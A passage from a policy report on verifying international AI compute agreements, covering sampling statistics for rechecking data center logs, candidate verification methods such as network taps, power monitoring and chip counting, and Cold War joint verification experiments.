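The claim covers only work in the log, so an operator could record every segment truthfully and still run a forbidden model on other chips. Baker describes a nuclear inspection system that concentrated on the facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. The group should therefore treat the search for unlogged computing as a separate question and not let anyone describe a clean log as proof that the data center did nothing else.

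The smallest violation that matters depends on why the governments want the rule. A company that secretly serves a cheaper, untested model saves little money if it does so in only 50 of 10,000 segments. But one segment might be enough for someone who wants a dangerous model's help with a single cyberattack. Engineers can work out what a cheater could do with 50 segments, and the governments then have to say whether they could accept that.

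### How many segments to check

Suppose the operator has committed to the log, so that nobody can change it unnoticed, and the verifier then picks segments at random and reruns them on trusted equipment. Let p be the share of segments that are false and n the number the verifier rechecks. A segment chosen at random is true with probability 1 − p. If the choices are independent, all n segments are true with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case the sample contains at least one false segment, so the probability of finding one is

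1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 50 false segments in 10,000, p is 0.005. If the verifier rechecks 200 segments, the probability that at least one of them is false is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. If she rechecks 600, it is about 95%. The formula allows her to pick the same segment twice. If she never does, the probabilities rise slightly, to about 64% and 95.5%.

The length of the log hardly matters as long as the share of false segments stays the same. About 600 checks would also be enough for a log of ten million segments if 0.5% of them were false. Smaller violations take many more checks to detect. If only five segments in 10,000 were false, the verifier would have to recheck about 4,500 different segments, nearly half the log, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

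She could instead check 200 segments a month. If the operator falsified 50 every month, she would have about a 95% chance of catching him by the end of the third month. This schedule would cost a third as much per month but miss the 30-day deadline in the problem statement, so it would suit a government that can wait three months.

The calculation so far assumes that true segments always pass. In practice, two computers may give slightly different results for the same work, or a machine may have a fault. If 0.1% of true segments fail the recheck, the same formula with p = 0.001 gives a probability of 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%, that an accurate log produces at least one failure in 600 checks. An honest operator would face an alarm in five or six months of a typical year.

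The verifier can reduce false alarms by ignoring the first one or two failures, but will then miss more cheats. The table shows the results if every false segment fails its recheck.

| Segments rechecked | Failures needed for an alarm | Honest log causes an alarm | Check misses 50 false segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 45% | 3% |
| 600 | 2 | 12% | 12% |
| 600 | 3 | 2% | 30% |
| 1,300 | 4 | 4% | 5% |

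No rule based on 600 checks meets both limits in the problem statement. The verifier needs about 1,300 checks, more than twice the number from the first calculation.

Engineers might be able to solve this with less work by rerunning each segment that fails. If honest segments fail independently, one will fail twice only about once in a million times. But if a faulty chip or a difference in software causes the failures, the second run will probably fail too. The group therefore has to learn why honest segments fail before it can say how many checks a treaty would need.

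### Why the tolerances come first

Suppose the two governments start checking without agreeing on a rule for handling failures, and two of 600 segments fail. The verifier's government points out that an honest operator's log would produce two or more failures only 12% of the time. The operator's government replies that this would still happen to an honest operator's data center more than once a year. Both are right, but each government now knows which rule would favor it. If they choose the rule before seeing any results, they cannot tell which side it will favor. The 1958 experts had not agreed on a rule in advance, and they changed their threshold in the middle of the conference.

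The chance that an operator cheated, given an alarm, depends on how common cheating was to begin with as well as on how good the test is. Under the rule of four failures in 1,300 checks, a government that expects one log in 100 to contain 50 false segments should put the chance of cheating after an alarm at about 18%. A government that expects half of all logs to contain that many should put it at about 96%. Rivals will rarely share the same suspicions, so they will not agree on how likely cheating is after an alarm. But they can agree in advance on what happens next, such as a second random sample within a week, and on how many failures in that sample would justify a formal complaint.

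The specimen mandate lets the governments set the tolerances. A 5% chance of missing a violation may be acceptable for a rule about product quality but too high for one about biological weapons. At the start, the governments could give the group two or three provisional sets of tolerances. The group would then report how many checks each set requires, how much delay it would cause and how much secret information it would expose. The governments would choose one set before anyone checked a real log.

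## Comparing the candidate verification methods

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. A verifier has to confirm that declared computing followed the rules, and that nobody did a large amount of undeclared computing, in either a known data center or a hidden one. The second task is necessary because a data center's log may omit some chips. Verification methods range from satellite photographs, which need nobody's permission, to equipment inside a rival's data centers.

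### Watching from outside

Governments already have several ways to look for undeclared data centers. Commercial satellites can show objects less than a meter across, so they can reveal cooling units and deliveries of computers, and infrared cameras can detect the heat that chips give off. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) adds electricity data, customs records and bank transfers to the list. If a region imports far more AI chips than its declared data centers need, some of the chips are probably somewhere else. Intelligence agencies can also use intercepted messages and informers.

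An analyst who knows how much electricity a site consumes can estimate how many calculations its chips could perform. Wasil and colleagues think such estimates may catch only large violations. A state could also try to avoid detection by building underground, putting its computers beside a power plant that hides their consumption, or making its own chips, which never pass through customs.

Outside observation cannot show what a chip is calculating. It can also expose the observer's secrets, because a government that accuses a rival based on a spy's report may have to reveal the spy. Other countries will find such an accusation hard to check.

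Members of a joint group could agree on what a declaration must contain, such as each site's power supply and number of chips, so that governments have specific claims to check against their own information. They could also use published images of known data centers to measure how small a site has to be before analysts miss it. They should not discuss how their countries spy on each other. Governments could separately promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, as the United States and Russia did in nuclear arms treaties.

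### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centers. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could record new ones at the factory. For existing chips, a state would declare its stock, inspectors would count the chips at each site, and cameras would then show whether anyone removed them. The count proves how many chips are at the declared sites but can't rule out others elsewhere.

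*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as currently deployable, though it takes a lot of labor and shows only what is there during a visit. The same survey cites a finding that the most demanding audits, which combine surprise visits, destructive tests and continuous monitoring to catch active deception, are not yet feasible. Video inspections would save travel, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates them as relatively established. It suggests that governments use such methods to enforce export controls now, to gain experience before a treaty requires them.

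A chip might also report its own location. Servers at known places would send it a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away. This could satisfy a verifier without revealing the chip's exact location to a rival's military. But the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can reply from another machine. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect that chips will need better protection against tampering first.

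To turn a count into a check on training, the verifier asks whether the chips' unexplained hours would be enough for a forbidden training run. Let F be the number of calculations in the smallest forbidden run, N the number of chips, r the number of useful calculations each chip performs per second, and t the length of the period in seconds. Together the chips can perform N × r × t calculations, so the forbidden run needs at least this share of their time:

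s = F / (N × r × t)

Wasil and colleagues give 10²⁵ calculations as the approximate size of the largest training runs in 2024. If F is 10²⁵ and a state has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, then s is about 0.096 over 30 days. The run would occupy roughly 9,600 chips for the whole month, so the state can rule it out by accounting for a little over 90% of its chips' time.

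Better algorithms make this much harder. If developers learn to build the same model with a tenth of the calculations, the forbidden run needs only about 1% of the chips' time, and the state has to account for more than 99% of that time. A cheat willing to take six months instead of one can also use fewer chips. An agreement that fixed F permanently would therefore become easier to evade every year. A joint group could estimate how quickly the threshold needs to fall, and governments could set dates for revising it.

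Cheaters might also spread training over many sites. The 9,600 chips in the example could be split between two data centers of about 5,000 each or among ten of about 1,000. Scher and Thiergart warn that exempting small sites could allow a large training run, because techniques for training across several locations are improving.

One response is to limit how fast groups of chips can communicate with the outside. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, while a model that answers customers mostly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but slow connections to everything else. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes similar limits and would require states to switch off any AI chips whose use verifiers could not check.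 The speed limits would be less useful if researchers found ways to train with much less communication.

The group would also have to decide which chips verification should cover. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification hardware, leaves consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors for later research. Harack and colleagues warn that the best consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips. Tracking gaming computers would be far more intrusive than tracking data centers, and to justify this, governments would need good evidence that a cheater could use gaming computers in large numbers.

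### Monitoring the power supply

During AI training, thousands of chips calculate together, drawing a lot of power, then exchange results, drawing less, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to detect this cycle with a meter on the power supply of an entire facility. Because the cycle's timing drifts when chips overheat or slow down, the method borrows a sonar technique for following a tone whose pitch drifts.

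In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training when the operator claimed to be running only inference (using finished models to answer requests). It raised false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations. With 288 such periods in a day, a verifier who reacted to every alarm would accuse an honest operator about three times a day. Using a full day of readings, the researchers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and still caught at least 87% of runs under the best disguise they tried. In small experiments, training an equally good model under this disguise took 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing.

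Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center, and they note that other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. They summarize two earlier tests with sensors closer to the chips. Both identified training with 97% or 98% accuracy, but accuracy in one fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. A joint group could record the power use of a test cluster to find out which legitimate tasks look like training.

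A power meter exposes little, but it cannot show which model is running, so it would not answer the specimen mandate's question.

### Recording network traffic for later checks

Devices on the network can collect much better evidence. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, contains the most detailed plan. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, and also wrote the newsletter report on the Berkeley workshop.

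The verifier first makes sure that every cable leaving a group of AI servers passes through a monitoring device called a network tap. The tap copies the traffic, computes a cryptographic commitment from it and sends only the commitment to the verifier. A simple glass splitter in the fiber gives the operator an identical copy of the tap's outgoing signal. The operator can then recompute the commitment and confirm that the tap sends nothing else.

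The operator keeps the original data and a log of what the servers did. Later the verifier picks some commitments at random, and the operator puts the matching data into a sealed set of computers. These computers check that the data fit the commitments, rerun the recorded work and report whether the results match. If the operator has changed or lost the data, the check fails.

The tap has to be thorough because an operator could hide messages in ordinary traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a device that also rewrites the parts of each packet that could hide a message and changes the packets' timing (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

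This device is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of a forbidden computation out through the monitored cables, but it would not directly stop the computation. Cankaya thinks it is more realistic for verifiers to keep other hidden channels, such as radio signals, below thousands of bits per second than to eliminate them.

Whether such a small leak matters depends on what the operator wants to steal or hide. At 1,000 bits per second, sending a one-terabyte model out of the building would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry about 324 megabytes of text a month, or tens of millions of words. The tap would be good at keeping a secretly trained model inside, but much worse at stopping someone from secretly asking a forbidden model for advice.

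Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the edge of a data center would cost less than 0.01% of the facility's price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data center. Connections between chips carry much more data and are harder to monitor. To check training, a verifier would need to either tap those connections or monitor a boundary around the entire training cluster.

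The rechecking step also has to allow for mismatches caused by rounding rather than cheating. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the answer. A machine that keeps only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and would do the same after adding another 4. If it added the two fours first, it would get 1,008 and round that to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they perform so many additions that small differences are common.

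Cankaya argues that the computers can reproduce the result exactly if the operator records the chip type, the model, the software, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. The evidence so far comes from an unoptimized prototype and a small model. If exact reproduction also works for large models, honest segments would rarely fail a recheck, and the verifier could use a much stricter rule for alarms. A joint group could try to reproduce results on each side's equipment.

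Engineers are beginning to combine these methods. The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps and rechecking on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another company, Lucid Computing, is preparing a test of several methods on 16 chips at a government-funded research institute.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarizes Amodo's review of the field. The algorithms for rechecking have advanced considerably, but Amodo rates the security of the checking computers, the installation of taps and physical audits as "not on track". Lucid says its own system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to expand from two servers to 100,000 chips. Both companies want more investment in verification, which makes their frankness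 about the gaps more credible.

### Confidential computing and hardware tampering

Some advanced chips already support confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program on data that the machine's operator cannot read and signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. To answer the specimen mandate's question, a protected chip could run the safety test and record a commitment to the model. Chips that later served customers would attest that the model they had loaded matched this commitment.

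The same technology can protect a recheck. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that records commitments at intermediate points in a training run or in a model's answers. A customer can then rerun selected parts inside a protected environment. The commitments show whether anyone has changed the records. The system allows for small numerical differences caused by rounding.

Confidential computing reveals very little if the chip is sound. But Beijing would have to trust a signature from an American company's chip, and Washington would have to trust one from Huawei. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded government. The operator keeps the chip in its own building, where its engineers can open it or tamper with its power supply.

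A manufacturer could also build a weakness into a chip. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no parts and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the alteration. Harack and colleagues say that inspectors cannot verify the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Inspectors could learn something about a batch by destroying a random sample, but the operator could still alter the remaining chips afterwards.

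Because of these problems, Harack and colleagues put more hope in simple devices outside the AI chip. These can use older manufacturing methods, and rivals could make them together or test them more easily. Baker and colleagues still consider protected chips worth developing because they could eventually leave the smallest margin for error. They call for open designs and a way to check a scanned chip against its published plan. A joint group could work on both using an older chip that contains no commercial secrets, and report which attacks would require physical access.

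### A neutral data center

The problem with rechecking is that somebody has to handle the secret data. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that the parties would build, inspect and guard together. The prover would bring in encrypted data, and the center's computers would confirm that it matched earlier commitments, run a program that both sides had approved, and release only the result.

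The verifier could bring secrets to a neutral data center too. A government might want to test a rival's model with questions about biological weapons, but publishing the questions would help terrorists and let developers train the model to pass. The data center would run the test without showing the questions to the developer or the model to the verifier.

This arrangement could prove a great deal, but a leak would be disastrous because the center would handle models worth billions of dollars. Both sides would also have to trust its computers. Cankaya points out that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

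Cankaya would therefore do without shared chips. The prover, the verifier and a third party would each supply a small cluster, and all three clusters would run the same check on the same data. The system would release an answer only if their results matched. A cheat would have to corrupt all three clusters to give a false result unnoticed.

Even this system can leak. A malicious machine could block the release by deliberately giving a wrong answer, and the interruption would pass one bit of information to the machine's owner. One bit is harmless, but thousands of apparent accidents could leak enough to matter, so the parties would need to agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

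They would also have to choose where to put the checking computers. If the computers are inside each monitored data center, secret data never leave the building, but every site becomes another place where something might leak. A single shared center would be easier to guard, but operators would have to send their most valuable data there. A joint group could compare the two plans and write a specification for each, though governments would have to choose which country hosts a shared center.

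Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the shared computers unnecessary. They let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret data behind it. Cankaya reports that one system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). At that rate, 600 proofs would take about five and a half days. The leading models are much larger, however, and the system uses whole-number arithmetic that does not exactly reproduce an AI chip's rounding.

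### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can reveal things that no device would detect, such as an undeclared data center. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the money it recovers. After Merrill Lynch agreed to a $415 million settlement in 2016, the commission awarded $83 million in 2018 to three people who had exposed the bank's misconduct.

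An AI engineer who reported her own government would face much greater danger than someone who reported a bank. The government might also prevent her from contacting the inspectors. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, so that she would not attract attention by asking for a meeting.

A violation is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. Suppose each person has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. With 200 people, the chance that at least one does is about 87%, but with 20 it is only 18%. In reality the chances are not independent, because a government would choose loyal people and threaten all of them. If AI systems take over more of the engineering, a violation may also require fewer people.

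Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well they work. Interviews can expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. Better lie detectors might help, but a government could use them against its own citizens. A joint group could draft a narrow list of permitted questions and rules for private interviews, while lawyers worked out what protection each government could credibly offer.

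### The methods side by side

| Method | What it can show | What it may expose | Readiness | What a joint group could settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, energy data and intelligence | Probable undeclared sites and unexplained chip purchases | The observer's sources | Governments already use these methods | What states must declare, and how small a site analysts can recognize |
| Chip counts and inspections | How many chips are at declared sites | Locations and layouts of sites | Inspectors could start now, but chips that report their location need better security | Which chips to count, and how much chip time can go unexplained |
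| Power meters | Whether training is probably under way | The site's power use | Simulations and small tests | Which honest tasks cause false alarms |
| Network taps and rechecking | Whether the log matches the recorded traffic | Models and customer data, if the checking computers leak | Early pilots | How to reproduce results exactly on different equipment |
| Confidential computing | Which program and model a chip used | Very little, unless someone breaks the chip's security | Available on leading chips, but perhaps not secure against governments | Which attacks work, and which need physical access |
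| Neutral data center | Whether a secret model or record passes an agreed test | The most valuable secrets of both sides | Design stage | Equipment, rules for faults and choice between one center and many |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What insiders know about violations | Anything else the insiders know | Could start soon, with uncertain results | Permitted questions and conditions for interviews |

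Network taps and rechecking look like the best place to start for a group with twelve months and the specimen mandate. They address the question directly and do not depend on new AI chips, and researchers can try them on a few servers. Power meters and chip counts matter more for an agreement that limits training.

### How the main studies differ

The main studies agree that states should combine several methods, because a cheater would then have to defeat all of them, and that the most informative methods are not ready. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the same people were involved in the studies. Brundage and Scher, who co-wrote the Oxford study, each helped write one of the others, and Wasil's team took a suggestion from Baker.

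The studies start from different assumptions. Harack and colleagues pessimistically assume that developers can train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover even that work. A verification system that works under all four assumptions should also work in easier circumstances, but it has to monitor small data centers as well as large ones.

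Baker and colleagues consider a narrower problem, the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. They describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They believe a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. Harack and colleagues, however, doubt that an agreement could rest on interviews and whistleblowers alone, though they value them as a second check that states can set up quickly. Their caution seems justified, since nobody knows how often engineers would report violations ordered by their own government.

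Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and rely on it where the technology falls short. For example, if a network device is not ready, a state could admit more inspectors. This would let an agreement begin sooner but expose more secrets, and governments that distrust each other might refuse. Wasil and colleagues mostly catalog ten methods, listing a precedent for each and a possible way to evade it. They say they did not search the field systematically.

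The time estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Harack and colleagues give several months as a best case for devices outside the chip, and expect a robust system to take a few years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think most methods still need years of research, but they expect a team could design and test one kind of secure processor, which could be attached to existing chips, in under two years. Baker and colleagues give no date in their summary, and say cheaters could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve a list of open problems.

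A government could therefore see a working demonstration within months and still be years from equipment it would trust to resist a rival's intelligence service. So far, Kimpson's power meter has worked only in simulation, and the pilots involve a handful of servers.

### Military systems

Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about verifying agreements on AI in weapons. An inspector can return to a data center every month, but an army will not let a rival repeatedly examine its drones or learn where they are. The army could also change a drone's software after an inspection. Verifying the presidents' promise on military decisions would require evidence of how soldiers used the system during a crisis. Harack and colleagues think robust agreements on cyberweapons are infeasible, since states can develop and store them in secret.

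Military data centers may be easier to verify. Harack and colleagues want researchers to explore small data centers in shipping containers, which inspectors could examine before the army moved them to a secret location. Monitoring equipment inside would then have to show that nobody had changed the computers, without revealing where they were. They also advise governments to keep AI chips away from other secret equipment, so that inspectors who visit one do not see the other.

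Negotiators might prefer to exempt military computing altogether, but a large exemption could defeat the agreement. In the earlier example, a forbidden training run needed about 9,600 of a state's 100,000 chips for a month. If the agreement exempted 10,000 chips for military use, the army could do the run entirely on chips that inspectors didn't monitor. A joint group could calculate how large an exemption each training limit would allow, without discussing what either army does with its chips.

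## Testing methods together

Researchers need measurements to learn how often an accurate data center log would fail a recheck, and which ordinary computing jobs look like AI training in power readings. Those measurements may not settle much if only one side makes them. In 1959, for example, Soviet seismologists could dismiss American readings by blaming the American instruments.

In a joint experiment, researchers from more than one state design, run and report a trial of a verification method together. Because both sides choose the instruments and watch them work, neither can easily dismiss the readings. The results can show how much cheating the method would miss, but governments still have to decide how much to tolerate.

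### Planning the experiment

The researchers begin with a question specific enough for a measurement to answer, such as whether inspectors who recheck 3,000 segments can tell if an operator ran the wrong model in 50 of 10,000. They then write a test plan that covers the equipment, the people who will operate it, the number of trials and the data each side will receive.

If the method will eventually be used on something secret, the researchers need a stand-in that resembles it in whatever the method measures. For example, they can test a network tap on a model that anyone can download instead of a company's private model, because the tap handles both in the same way.

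They also need a red team to try to defeat the method. The method's designers should not serve on it, because they will mostly think of attacks they have already blocked. Everyone should agree before the first trial on what counts as a pass. Afterwards both sides receive the same data and sign one report that includes the failures.

Scientists in the 1980s did only some of this, partly because their governments would not allow more.

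### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev suspended nuclear tests. President Reagan would not join him, partly because he doubted that anyone could verify a ban. At a Moscow workshop in May 1986, the physicist Thomas Cochran proposed an experiment to address that doubt. His employer, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, would run seismic stations with the Soviet Academy of Sciences near both countries' main test sites.

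The Soviet government approved the idea within six days, according to *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987). Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the academy and an adviser to Gorbachev, recalled that he had already talked to Gorbachev and to Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, and had permission (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, 1997).

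The US government had no connection with the project and was officially skeptical, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Nuclear Monitoring Sites in U.S. Proposed for Soviets*. But NRDC got an export license for the equipment in little more than a week, helped by its chairman's connections in the administration, as von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recall in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*.

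NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks, and the scientists set up the first station on July 9. By the end of August they had three stations, about 200 kilometers from the Soviet test site. They later drilled holes 70 to 100 meters deep into granite to shield seismometers from surface noise.

The American and Soviet scientists jointly described their research questions in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987). They wanted to know how well seismic waves traveled through the rock in Kazakhstan and how much the ground there shook on an ordinary day, which determines the smallest explosion a station can detect.

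The answers mattered because American researchers had calculated that 40 stations, 25 of them in the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on tests above one kiloton, even if a cheating country muffled the explosion in a cavity. The experts of 1958 had wanted at least 160 posts for a threshold of five kilotons. The American researchers assumed that engineers could find quiet sites and that high-frequency waves would travel far through Soviet rock. According to Cochran, early data from the stations were consistent with both assumptions. In *Studies of High-Frequency Seismic Noise in Eastern Kazakhstan*, Vernon and Stolyrov (1988) found that ground noise at most of the relevant frequencies was roughly the same as an existing monitoring network had recorded.

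Both governments restricted the work. When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, it made the scientists switch off their instruments around each test. A military official flew to each station a few days before the test to seal the instruments, and the scientists could restart them only after an official returned. Getting the American team back to the stations took so long that the instruments were off about half the time during the first two months.

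Soviet officials argued that the project was about verifying a ban, not measuring Soviet weapons. Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987) reports that the two organizations had never settled whether the stations could record nuclear tests, though they had agreed in writing that the research did not require it. As an unintended benefit, the shutdown orders gave the Americans their first official notice of Soviet tests.

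In September 1986 the Reagan administration put a condition on the visas of five Soviet seismologists. They could visit the proposed sites around the Nevada test site only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a measuring technique that the administration wanted Moscow to accept. CORRTEX estimates the size of an explosion from a cable buried near it, so it would be of little use for policing a complete ban. Moscow would not let the seismologists attend. They got seven days in the United States and, while in California, chose the Nevada sites from slides, rock samples and maps.

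Soviet scientists applied again in February 1987, and the administration set the same conditions. They did not work at a station near the Nevada test site until April 1988, when the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Testing Verification* described their arrival.

The scientists got around the Soviet restriction by moving farther away. In June 1987 NRDC and the academy agreed that five stations more than 1,000 kilometers from the Soviet test site would be allowed to record nuclear tests. An AI group could make a similar compromise if an operator refused to allow a sensor beside the chips but would accept one at the edge of the building.

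In September 1987 the scientists set off three chemical explosions near the test site, two of ten tons and one of twenty. They chose these sizes to imitate a one-kiloton nuclear test muffled in a cavity. All three stations recorded strong high-frequency signals. Waves from an earthquake south of New Zealand arrived about a minute before those from one of the explosions, and the scientists could easily tell the two apart. Charles Archambeau, who led the seismic research, concluded that stations well over 1,000 kilometers away could detect a muffled one-kiloton test.

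That conclusion depended on how well a cavity muffles an explosion. Ten or twenty tons is a hundredth or a fiftieth of a kiloton, so the comparison seems to be based on a cavity making an explosion look 50 to 100 times smaller. In 1958, the RAND physicists had calculated a reduction of up to 300 times. Von Hippel and colleagues call that figure exaggerated, but three chemical explosions in the open ground could not disprove it. Settling the argument would have required an explosion in a real cavity.

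The stations were more useful in another dispute. American officials had accused the Soviet Union of testing bombs larger than the 150 kilotons that an earlier treaty allowed. They had estimated the sizes from seismic waves, but waves lose less strength in the rock under Kazakhstan than under Nevada, so a Soviet bomb looked bigger than an American one of the same size. The scientists could use the stations in Kazakhstan to record American tests of known size, measure how much the rock weakened the waves, and correct the estimates. Cochran said the early results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

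### A warhead in the Black Sea

In 1988, Cochran and Velikhov turned to nuclear weapons on ships, a more sensitive subject. The two governments had agreed in December 1987 to test ways of verifying limits on sea-launched cruise missiles, but had not yet done so. Nuclear and conventional versions of these missiles often looked identical. Soviet scientists disagreed about how far away a radiation detector could find a warhead. One academician claimed several kilometers, while a joint study by Soviet and American scientists had calculated tens of meters.

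Gorbachev ordered the military to provide a warhead over the strenuous objections of Yuli Khariton, who directed one of the Soviet weapons laboratories. Khariton later told Frank von Hippel about this, according to *The Black Sea Experiment* (Cochran, 2011). The American scientists took part as private citizens.

On July 5, 1989, American scientists boarded the Soviet cruiser *Slava* off Yalta. Soviet officials told them that the ship's only nuclear weapon was the warhead on a missile in one launch tube. American and Soviet scientists brought seven kinds of detector, from portable instruments to equipment mounted on a truck and a helicopter.

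The American instrument measured gamma rays, radiation whose energies show which substance gave it off. It recorded about 393 rays a second on the tube above the warhead, 36 on the empty tube beside it and 11 farther along the deck. According to Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, the energies revealed uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main ingredients of nuclear weapons. They calculated that the same detector could probably have identified both materials in ten minutes from four meters above the warhead.

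A Soviet helicopter carrying a neutron detector found the warhead from about 70 meters away. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) reports that the Soviet navy already had this system, called "Sovietnik". Two other Soviet systems failed. A truck-mounted detector on a neighboring vessel could not distinguish the warhead from natural radiation in the ship's steel, and another on shore was too far away. These failures were also useful because they showed negotiators which equipment not to rely on.

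The experiment was much less informative about cheating, because the scientists knew where the warhead was and nobody tried to hide it. Fetter and colleagues calculated that a thick layer of tungsten inside the tube could have concealed the warhead, though an inspector could have found the shielding by looking or passing gamma rays through the tube. A red team could have tested this by shielding some tubes and leaving others empty, without telling the inspectors which was which.

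The test plan also didn't specify how long the Americans could measure. The night before the test, Cochran learned that he would have only ten minutes, and a KGB officer stood over the team to enforce the limit. The Americans added setup and calibration periods before the official count and collected data for about 24 minutes. They got better readings, but a future host might remember the trick and allow less access. The two sides could have avoided the problem by agreeing on the time in advance.

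The scientists also disagreed about what the readings had exposed. Fetter and colleagues tried to work out the warhead's design and found that many combinations of materials and dimensions fitted the data equally well. They concluded that short measurements could not reveal sensitive details, but Russian weapons laboratories disputed this. Cochran was later told that weapons scientists at Livermore had identified the general type of weapon by finding the closest match in a library of American warhead designs. This was more than his own team had managed, though he thought it did no harm to Soviet security.

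Fetter and colleagues had also detected a decay product of uranium-232, which forms in nuclear reactors. They concluded that the Soviet Union must have made the warhead's uranium from reprocessed reactor fuel. An inspector did not need to know this to confirm that a warhead was present. In case future measurements did expose secrets, they suggested detectors that would record only a few energies. But one of their example energies pointed to uranium-232, so such a detector could still have revealed where the uranium came from.

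American and Soviet scientists met twice that year to compare results and agreed on the successes and the weaknesses. But in December 1989 General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to Cochran that nobody had yet found an effective way to verify limits on naval nuclear weapons.

### Britain, Norway and the information barrier

An information barrier measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as a green or red light. In 2007, scientists from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment and four Norwegian laboratories began building one together. Norway's foreign ministry and Britain's defense ministry oversaw the work, according to the two countries' 2015 paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*.

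Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Britain from helping it learn to make them. The scientists therefore agreed to keep the whole exchange unclassified. They also invited VERTIC, a nongovernmental organization that specializes in verification, to observe.

Norway and the United Kingdom jointly designed an information barrier, and each country built one, as *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) explains. A gamma-ray detector sends its readings to an electronic box. The box checks whether they match the declared material, shows a green light if they do and a red light if they do not, and deletes them.

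An inspector who sees only a light has to trust that the box works correctly. To make the box easier to examine, the scientists built it from ordinary commercial parts in removable modules. Before a measurement, an inspector could ask the host to swap any module and take the original away for testing. After the measurement, she could inspect every module except the one that had processed the secret data.

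In June 2009 the two countries tested the barriers in a mock inspection in Norway. They swapped roles, so Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling one of its last ten bombs, and Britain played "Luvania", a country without nuclear weapons that sent inspectors. The swap reduced the risk of revealing British secrets and let each side see the problem from the other's position. The "bomb" contained radioactive cobalt-60 in place of uranium or plutonium.

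For several days the inspectors followed the material from one sealed container to the next. They used tags, seals, cameras and radiation monitors to make sure nobody removed or replaced it. The hosts took away phones and watches, searched the inspectors with a metal detector and reviewed every page of their numbered notepads. Host staff made all the measurements under the inspectors' supervision, and both information barriers worked.

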